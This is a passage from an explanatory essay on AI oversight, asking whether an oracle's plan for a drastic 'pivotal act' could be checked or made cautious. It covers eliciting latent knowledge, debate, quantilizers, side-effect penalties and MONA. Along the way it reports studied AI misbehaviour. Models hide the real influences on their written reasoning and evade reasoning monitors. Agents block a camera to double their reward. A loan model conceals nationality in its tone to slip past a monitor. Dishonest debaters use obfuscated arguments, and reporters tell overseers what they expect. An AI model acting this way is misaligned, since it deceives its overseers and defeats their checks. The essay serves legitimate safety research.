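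In mathematics, an AI system has produced an answer that its expert reviewers do not fully understand, before any system has produced a plan for a pivotal act, as far as anyone knows. This order of events counts mildly against Shah's hope. This evidence may be weaker than it seems, because some of the difficulty lies in the writing. A mathematician at New York University told Scientific American that some of the October texts were "AI slop". A well-written version of the same argument might be much easier to follow.

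### Whether many modest answers could add up

Christiano rejected the assumption that one act must stop every rival. He thought AI systems that do what people want could shorten the dangerous period in ordinary ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that badly aligned AI is dangerous, and taking up opportunities that such an AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He expected early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects that at first involve many people. An oracle used in this way would give thousands of answers that people could test.

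Yudkowsky had already resisted a version of this in 2021, when Ngo proposed that the pivotal act might be to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that such help would require an AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in tremendous detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanosystems. Ngo called this a crux of their disagreement. A proposed alignment method is also harder to check than most research. Christiano conceded that developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so a working product would not show that its makers had solved alignment.

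Small errors accumulate too. If each of 1,000 answers has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw that reviewers miss, the chance that none has one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a project done in small steps, people can usually find and repair such flaws, since each does limited damage. They are less likely to find harm that appears only when many steps are combined, like the damage to the ozone layer.

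## Asking the oracle to explain its plan

People who cannot work out what a plan will do could ask the oracle. It must have forecast some of the plan's consequences, because it picked the plan to bring one of them about. Its owners could therefore accept only plans that come with an explanation they can follow. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on supervising capable AI systems, expresses the hope that a human will have fully understood why each answer people rely on is correct.

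The rule matters most for plans that people cannot check by themselves, and it protects them only if the explanation meets three demands:

- It is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons why the oracle picked this plan over the others.
- It is complete, meaning that it mentions every effect that matters to the people affected.
- It is followable, meaning that its readers can understand each step, and how the steps support the conclusion, in the time they have.

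### One plan and three explanations

Suppose a city asks an oracle how to end its summer power cuts. The oracle proposes putting batteries in 40,000 homes, charging them at night and drawing on them in the evening. This plan scored best because one central program can switch on all the batteries within a second. But a faulty update to that program would switch them all off at once and black out the city on a hot evening.

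The oracle might explain the plan with 30,000 pages of simulation results, which include the real reason for the choice and, on page 21,407, the blackout. The explanation is faithful and complete, but nobody can follow it.

The oracle might explain in a single page that the plan won because the central program reacts so quickly. This explanation is true and clear but incomplete, because it leaves out the faulty update.

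Another page might list every effect, including the blackout, but give the low price of batteries as the reason for the choice. To avoid the blackout, the city's engineers sensibly replace the central program with a separate controller in each home. The batteries now react too slowly, and the power cuts return. The page was complete but unfaithful, and the engineers relied on its stated reason to decide which part of the plan they could safely change.

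An oracle can mention only the effects it has forecast. If someone had asked the chemists of 1930 to explain their refrigerants, an honest answer would have left out the damage to the ozone layer. Barnes and Christiano limit their goal accordingly in *Debate update*, a report on experiments with human debaters. If a model recommends a plan because of its consequences, they want it to report those consequences too. They set aside harm that the model does not foresee.

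### Explanations in Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would explain its answers with a summary. A person or another AI could ask for a fuller justification of any argument in it, much as scientists question each other's results. If the summary in the battery example put the evening shortage at no more than 80 megawatts, an engineer could ask where that number came from, receive the demand records, and then ask why past demand should predict next summer's.

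Several features of the design should make such explanations easier to follow and more reliable. The system would build them from statements that are either true or false, so it can calculate the probability of a whole chain:

P(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A chain of 50 steps, each 99% likely given the ones before it, is only about 60% likely to be true throughout. Readers who agree with every step could easily miss this. The system would also favour short theories. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a theory that takes 10 more bits to write down starts out 1,024 times less probable, so it has to predict the data better to make up the difference.

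Even so, they expect the most precise answers to "generally remain uninterpretable", as many human judgements do. A physicist who knows the equations for flowing water may still judge by eye where a stream will go, and be unable to explain how. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, the predictor can either give a probability directly or average over a few statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. When it averages, the statements help to produce the number, so they are at least part of the real reason for it. When it answers directly, any explanation comes afterwards, and nothing obvious forces that explanation to match what the neural network did.

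### When the justification is too long to read

People who can question any step of an oracle's explanation may not have time to question them all. Suppose each claim in the explanation rests on three more basic claims, and the justification goes 16 levels deep. The bottom level would have 3¹⁶ claims, about 43 million. At a minute per claim, one reader would need about 360 working years to check them. A team of 100 would need more than three and a half years, longer than the two years that Yudkowsky allows the first owners of AGI in the best case, and no member of the team would have seen the whole argument.

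The owners could read the summary and follow a few branches to the bottom. If one of the 43 million claims is false, they will almost certainly miss it. They would have to rely on the oracle's word that the rest is sound, so they need a way to get it to report what its calculations contain.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is difficult. Latent knowledge is information a model uses to make predictions but leaves out of its output. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves.

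The AI system that runs the SmartVault contains a predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences, most of them too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the predicted footage. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or that tampers with the camera, can produce footage that looks just as good as footage from a sequence that protects the diamond. The SmartVault is an agent, but people would have the same problem judging a plan from an oracle that printed the chosen sequence.

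The predictor can forecast the footage from a hacked camera only if its calculations somehow take the hacking into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

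This training could produce either of two reporters:

direct translator: answers with what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond

human simulator: answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage

In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistake. When a plan is good enough to fool the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

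The owners of an oracle might ask whether a plan does anything they would object to. If the oracle is a human simulator, it would answer with what they would have concluded from reading the plan themselves. The answer would be easy to follow but would tell them nothing new. Barnes and Christiano expect this to be the usual outcome, because almost any reward scheme will favour answers that sound plausible to supervisors who have no independent way to learn the truth.

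More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for better ideas. *ELK prize results* describes an entry that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where a thief has taken the diamond in only one. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers with something unrelated to the diamond. The centre returned to the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* by looking for cases where a model predicts a safe-looking diamond for an unusual reason. As far as is publicly known, no training method reliably produces the direct translator.

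Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI with this problem in mind. The system records "someone claimed x" separately from x, and treats the truth of x as one possible cause of the claim, alongside the writer's motives, so it doesn't simply take what people write as true. It is less clear that this solves the diamond problem. If nobody can check a claim, a theory in which x is true and a theory in which x merely looks true to careful people may fit the data about equally well.

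### Debate between two AI systems

Another approach sets two systems against each other instead of trying to make a single system candid. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the following procedure.

1. People put a question, or a proposed action, to two AI systems.
2. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
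4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The judge does not need to understand the whole subject. Imagine that one system has written a large change to a computer program and another criticizes it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The author traces the calculation to show that it does not. The critic objects to one step that relies on a shared library. The author cites the library's manual, and the critic replies that the manual describes a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed. In the same way, a critic of the city's battery plan could ask what happens after a faulty update, and the judge would learn about the blackout without reading 30,000 pages.

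*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a human example of the danger and of how a critic might catch it. Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them could read every sentence but did not see how much power they were giving him. An equally skilled lawyer on the other side could have pointed to the phrases.

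A skilled critic could guide a judge along one path through an argument of 43 million claims, leaving the judge only 16 decisions to make. But the critic has to know which path leads to the flaw. The 2018 mathematical results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, such as allowing evasive or ambiguous answers. They could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a few false steps that neither side can identify. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing an error.

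They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but finding out which would bring the honest debater much closer to factoring the number, which no known method can do in a practical time. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge examines in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who examines 100 at random will miss the false one 90% of the time.

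Barnes and Christiano admit that the honest debater might win this dispute by pointing out that factoring is known to be hard. They found no such reply for their physics questions, which were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments on those questions were also long. One ran to about 30 claims before it was half finished, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure to settle the claims at the bottom. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search or would take many errors to overturn, and that many important decisions do not rest on arguments of either kind.

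An oracle that isn't trying to deceive anyone could also produce a long safety argument with one bad step, and a second system checking the argument could miss the error.

One remedy is to make the first debater write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. The second debater then picks one step for the judge to examine. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a proof that this works and that the honest side needs little more computation than it took to find the answer. But an AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts that people cannot judge, and the full argument may be too long for any computer to write out.

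### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two systems different jobs to avoid the long transcript. The prover argues for an answer, while the estimator only gives probabilities and never has to find a flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if the two tend to agree.
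2. The prover declares that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, which together imply a new probability for the original one.
4. The prover is rewarded if the probability moved in the direction it declared, and loses if it moved the other way.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process with a larger stake.
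6. At the end, a human judges the last claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

In each round, the prover's expected reward is

stake × d × (new probability − old probability),

where d is +1 if the prover declared the old probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Suppose the estimator put the chance that a dam will hold at 60%, and its figures for the separate parts of the dam imply only 40%. A prover that had declared the 60% too high earns 0.2 times the stake.

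The prover now gains little by hiding a flaw, because the resulting errors in the estimator's probabilities are small. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 10 smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among 10 more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

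The guarantee depends on a quantity called stability, written ρ. If shifting the probability of every smaller claim by some small amount can change the conclusion by at most ρ times that amount, the argument is ρ-stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, the majority would still hold, and this argument has ρ = 4. If the conclusion needs all 10 of its supporting claims to be true, ρ is 10. For an argument d levels deep, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average reward:

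an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

any prover, against a suitable estimator, earns at most P(its answers are correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that more computation by the estimator makes smaller. Since a prover that is often wrong earns less than an honest one, training that maximises the reward should lead to correct answers. The honest prover must also be able to answer all of the smaller claims itself.

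The protocol rejects some true arguments. When a conclusion depends on a long chain of claims that must all hold, the estimator can defeat the argument by casting a little doubt on each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one. Unstable arguments also require many debates before training gets a useful signal. The number grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, it is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

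The theorem is also some way from a working system. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof needs the true answers to construct it, so nobody can run that procedure. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for 10. The theorem assumes that the final human verdict is right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. The version of July 2026 also corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly.

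The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. That may be enough for training a system that reviews thousands of code changes, because a few bad approvals can be reversed. But the owners of an oracle would act only once on a plan to stop every rival, and a good average would not help them if that plan was one of the exceptions.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation an oracle's owners would want. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that Claude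 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention it. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning was faithful in as few as 25% of cases. Researchers reported in 2026 that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

Other researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used a single set of exam questions and only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Another found that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors, so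 its explanation could be faithful but incomplete. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes evade people or programs that monitor their reasoning.

These experiments may understate how informative written reasoning would be for a complicated plan. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it could hardly design a city's power supply that way, so more of its actual reasoning would have to appear in the text. Even then, readers could not tell from the text which reasons were missing.

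### Whether debate helps weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on 10 scientific and technological discoveries that took expert knowledge to judge. The researchers guarded against judges who already knew the answers. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward (p = 0.028). Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right.

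The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase has a p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence of a benefit. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate improved their accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looks at a narrower use, in which a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers as good or bad, for use in training. It also describes a 2025 study of four contests between an overseer and a more capable system: the party game Mafia, debate, finding a hidden weakness in code, and war games. Debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in all four contests the rate fell as the overseen system became stronger. Owners who ask an oracle for a plan they could not have devised are overseeing a system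 much more capable than they are.

The improvement from 41% to 58% is a good experimental result, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five. That error rate is too high for deciding whether to follow a plan that affects the whole world.

### What current methods can explain, and for which plans

Current methods come closest to producing explanations that people can follow. Models can summarise a complicated plan in ordinary language and answer questions about any part of it, and a good critic can reduce a long dispute to one point that a layperson can settle. Current methods only partly ensure that explanations are complete, because a second system can point out an effect that the first left out only if it has forecast the effect and the judge understands why it matters. No current method reliably makes explanations faithful. In the experiments with planted hints, some explanations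 were unfaithful even when the real reason was a single sentence in the question.

Faithfulness matters less when readers can check the argument themselves, as they can with a machine-checked proof. Barnes and Christiano observe that even an honest debater may have to argue for an answer differently from how they reached it, because they relied on intuition that the judge does not share. Readers need the oracle's real reasons when they have to rely on parts of the argument they cannot examine.

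The owners can install the city's batteries without a guarantee. They can start with a few hundred, ask a second system to look for trouble, and rely on many separate pieces of evidence, so that one mistaken claim would not ruin the case for continuing. A plan to stop every rival at once would probably need many things to go right together: the device must work, it must stop when it should, no rival may escape, and no government may respond with war. The prover-estimator protocol would tend to reject an argument that depends on so many claims together, even if every claim were true. Without the protocol, the owners would have to take much of the argument on trust.

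## Asking only for cautious plans

Owners who cannot follow an oracle's explanation could give up on the best plan and ask for a good one that stays close to what people already do and understand. Ngo suggested something similar in 2021, when he proposed systems that reason about consequences under constraints that reduce the risk. According to Shah's draft summary in his emails with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered that people could build such systems, but that the constraints tend to weaken the reasoning and the first AGI will probably not look like that.

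How much weaker an oracle's plans become depends on how its designers make it cautious. Researchers have developed at least four methods: picking at random among good plans, subtracting points for side effects, assuming the worst, and rewarding steps that people approve of.

### Picking at random from the better plans

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a paper in which Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed the quantilizer, an AI system that searches less hard for ways to do its task. Her example of the problem it addresses was a system assigned to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid crashing the market with its trades.

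1. Its designers choose a trusted distribution D, which gives each possible plan a probability. D might match how likely a person is to propose the plan.
2. The system scores the plans by how well they should achieve the goal.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring plans, down to the point where they make up a fraction q of D.
4. It picks one of these at random, with the same relative odds as in D.

With q = 1 the system imitates D, and as q shrinks it behaves more like an ordinary search for the best plan. If several plans tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D.

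*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the plans to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, even if they can't be sure that any particular apple is good.

The guarantee follows from step 4, which can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in D:

Q(plan) ≤ D(plan) / q

Here Q(plan) is the probability that the quantilizer picks the plan. If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by the harm of each plan and adding them up gives

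Σ Q(plan) × harm(plan) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(plan) × harm(plan).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the owners drew a plan straight from D. Suppose one trusted plan in a million causes a catastrophe, and q is one in a thousand. The risk is then at most one in a thousand, and it reaches that level only if every catastrophic plan scores in the top thousandth. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it causes a catastrophe, the risk stays at about one in a million.

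The owners need only a distribution that rarely produces harmful plans, so they don't have to list the possible harms or even think of them. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. One modelled on the plans of competent chemists in 1930 would have included chlorofluorocarbons, which were later found to damage the ozone layer.

A language model that imitates human writing is an obvious candidate for producing cautious plans, but what it imitates depends on the prompt. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a perfect text predictor that is prompted for a paper solving the alignment problem and writes one. The same predictor could also continue an account of a malevolent superintelligence and correctly describe everything it did next. If the owners' prompt describes a brilliant enough plan, the model may write one that no person would.

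Designers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1/q plans from the trusted source and taking the best. A plan must be drawn to be chosen, so the same bound applies. In the earlier example, where 1 plan in 1,000 had a flaw that raised its score by 4 points, the best of 100 plans had the flaw about 9% of the time, just under the 10% that the bound allows. Drawing a thousand plans is practical, but drawing a billion hardly is. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

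*when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other method gives a better guarantee when the harm is unknown. If a method makes some plan much more than 1/q times as likely as it was in D, all the hidden harm might lie in that plan. Systems that subtract points for unusual plans and then choose the highest-scoring one have the same weakness, because they too settle on a single plan. A commenter in *explained simply quantilizers* considered this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since chatbot developers already penalise a model for drifting from its starting point.

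A system that aims only for a good enough result might still get it by building a ruthless optimiser. MIRI argued that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation were bizarre under its base distribution D. That was a reasonable hope in 2015, but by 2026 "have an AI system do it" is among the first things people propose, so delegation would no longer be rare in a distribution of human plans.

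### When useful plans are rarer than harmful ones

Suppose only one trusted plan in a billion would stop every rival. It would not have to be very exotic. Nine independent choices, each of which people get right one time in ten, make a plan that rare. To pick such a plan reliably, the owners must set q to about one in a billion. If one trusted plan in a million is still catastrophic, the bound becomes

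(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 1,000.

The bound excludes nothing, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A 1% bound would require that at most one trusted plan in 100 billion be catastrophic, and no one has seen enough plans to establish that.

If s is the share of trusted plans that would succeed and c the share that would cause a catastrophe, the chance of success is at most s/q and the bound on catastrophe is c/q. The ratio of these two bounds is s/c for every q, so in this example the owners can make the catastrophe less likely only by making success less likely in the same proportion.

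The guarantee is therefore useful when people would propose more successful plans than catastrophic ones. In the thread beneath Raemon's dialogue, Ngo called it an open question whether solving alignment is harder than killing everyone. A commenter replied that killing everyone should be easy, because people survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres. That seems right across all possible plans, but hardly anyone would propose killing everyone, so the catastrophic plans in D would mostly be mistakes. Such mistakes are probably most common among plans for drastic acts, which would rank highest if the request were to stop every rival.

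Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. MIRI noted that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes n choices in a row, each with the same q, a particular sequence can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it is under D. If q is one in a thousand, that factor can reach a billion after three answers that build on each other. So when owners ask for a plan in stages, the bound on each stage does not apply to the whole plan.

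*When to use quantilization* recommends the method for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where people have expressed everything that matters in the score or in their own behaviour. It leaves open whether any pivotal task meets both conditions. It also points out that quantilizers lose their guarantee if hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. D might then look safe on average only because some plans do great unnoticed good, and the quantilizer might skip those plans.

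### Penalties for side effects

Designers could also score each plan for success and subtract points for its side effects. Measuring side effects without listing them is hard. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task, and the penalty is based on the system's estimate of how much an action would change its ability to achieve them. In their experiments in small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals made the system more careful.

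*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formulas, which in simplified notation are

penalty(action) = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

adjusted score = score − λ × penalty / scale,

where Qᵢ is how well the system could still do on auxiliary goal i, and a larger λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose a system has to clear a building site, and one auxiliary goal is to produce honey. If it fells the old lime trees, its honey score drops from 8 to 3. If it builds around them, the score drops only to 7. The penalties are 5 and 1, so the system tends to spare the trees, although nobody told it that they matter.

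The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages a system from acquiring abilities it doesn't need. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds that counting both helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

A plan to stop every rival will incur a huge penalty, because its purpose is to take away many people's ability to develop AI. If the owners left AI development out of the auxiliary goals, the penalty would still include the many other things that anyone with the power to close every AI laboratory in the world can do.

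The penalty measures how large a change is, not whether people would welcome it. If the pivotal act and a catastrophic plan both score 100 for success and have a penalty of 80, no value of λ blocks one and permits the other. The penalty even counts against averting a disaster, because if a rival will destroy the world unless the owners act, a plan that saves it differs enormously from doing nothing.

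The method also relies on forecasts, so an effect that the system does not foresee adds nothing to the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses a different weakness, that designers have to guess λ. It allows any scoring function in place of the ability scores and adjusts λ during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This would suit a system making thousands of small decisions, but a pivotal act happens once, so there is no long run in which to correct λ.

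### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids doing things for the first time. The agent has a mentor, who may be a person, and it chooses each action as follows.

1. It weights many models of the world by how probable the evidence makes them.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
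3. It finds the worst expected result that any of these models gives for each course of action, and prefers the course whose worst result is best.
4. It asks the mentor to choose if the mentor looks likely to do much better, or if the worst result of every course is a reward of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns ½, the agent learns to favour the first.

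Their main safety theorem is that, for any event of a suitable kind that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers need not describe the event or know that it is possible.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true model of the world. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Before the event, no evidence can tell the two apart. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the twin among its models, expects a worst-case reward of zero from causing the event, and either does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that it causes the event anyway is at most

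(1 − β) / w,

where w is the weight that the agent gave the twin at the start. If w is one in a million and the designers want a risk below 1%, β must be at least 0.99999999. Events that take longer to describe have twins with smaller weights, so guarding against a complicated catastrophe requires even more pessimism, which also makes the agent refuse more harmless novelties.

The theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and that a program with limited computing power could detect the event from the agent's records. The mentor must also be someone who would not cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter admit that a computer could run the agent only with very simple sets of models, but they hope practical approximations will keep some of its safety.

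Nobody has ever shut down every AI project in the world, so a successful pivotal act would also be unprecedented. The theorem applies equally to welcome and unwelcome novelties. If the agent is pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe, it will probably also avoid an unprecedented rescue that is equally easy to describe, unless the mentor carries it out first. The owners would be the mentors, and they asked for a plan because they could not stop their rivals themselves. An oracle built this way would mostly defer to them on the problem they had asked it to solve.

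### Rewarding approval instead of results

Developers can also change what they reward during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want if they understood them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, credits early steps with the rewards that come later. The system can therefore learn to set up a later success in ways that no one understands.

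MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this link. Each step earns only

immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The overseer must make the estimate without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its score rose, but its code did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the model scored lower but wrote better code.

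In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided the case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions. Even when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the model trained in the ordinary way still concealed it, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

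In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box in the hole. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for double the reward, but the MONA agent pushed in only one.

Reward hacking returned when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish the job and used its result as the approval. The system then learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy.

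Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to judge the agent's moves. His best run with a learned model also had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He trained that agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and attributes the result mostly to too little training. The result therefore does not show how much imperfect approval reduces performance.

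MONA does not prevent a system from cheating within a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers instead of computing them. It also leaves the system a reason to manipulate its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough to judge accurately, which may be difficult when the system is very capable.

The method would reward an oracle for plans that people find promising rather than for plans that have worked. That removes much of the selection for hidden ways to succeed, but it also rules out some brilliant plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move in the second game that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as superb. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They require overseers only to see why a step helps,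 not to be able to devise the whole plan. Whether that allows a plan strong enough to stop every rival depends on how much easier it is to check a plan than to devise one, which Christiano and Wentworth dispute.

### How caution trades against strength

Yudkowsky thinks all such proposals are self-contradictory. In the emails he dismissed the request for "safely weak systems that do world-savingly strong tasks". He expects any plan cautious enough to be safe to be useless.

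Shah expected constraints on reasoning, such as limiting a system to stating plans, to raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of trade-offs in which developers give up some capacity for surprising excellence in return for better evidence that the results will be good. Quantilizers make this trade-off easy to calculate. The table assumes that one in a million trusted plans is catastrophic. It compares a goal that one in 100,000 trusted plans would achieve with a goal that only one in a billion would achieve.

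| q | Highest possible risk of catastrophe | Chance of achieving the easier goal | Chance of achieving the harder goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | no limit | 100% | 100% |

Shah is right that the risk rises gradually, and for the easier goal the owners have real choices. For the harder goal, Yudkowsky is right, because the guarantee disappears long before success becomes likely. The second column shows the worst case, so a quantilizer with no guarantee might still give a harmless plan, but its owners could not rely on that.

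People can also make a hard goal easier by learning. In 1900 hardly anyone would have proposed a sensible plan to fly an aeroplane across the Atlantic, but by 1927 several crews were competing to fly from New York to Paris. They could plan such flights because pilots and engineers had learned from many thousands of shorter ones, including the crashes. A cautious oracle could likewise suggest plans slightly beyond current practice, let people try them, and base its next plans on what they learned. The mathematical bound would not cover the whole series, because its factors multiply, so safety would depend on what people learned between steps. This process may take longer than the two years that Yudkowsky allows.

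How much strength the owners need remains in dispute. A participant in the thread beneath Raemon's dialogue asked why danger should begin at one particular level of difficulty rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard. Experiments have not settled this. The published tests of MONA use two-step tasks and a toy grid, and *when to use quantilization* left the question of pivotal tasks to future experiments.

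To choose a row of the table, the owners would also need to know how often trusted plans end in catastrophe. One in a million was only an illustration, and for plans as drastic as stopping every AI laboratory in the world, there is no track record from which to work out the real figure.

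## Estimating the probability that a plan does harm

Owners with no track record for plans like theirs could still ask for a forecast. An insurer can price the first launch of a new rocket by combining what engineers know about its engines, fuel and software. An AI system could likewise combine what people know about chemistry, weather and politics into a harm estimate, which is the probability that following a plan causes a specified harm. If the estimate is above the owners' limit, they refuse the plan. They can do this without understanding the plan's steps or an explanation of them.

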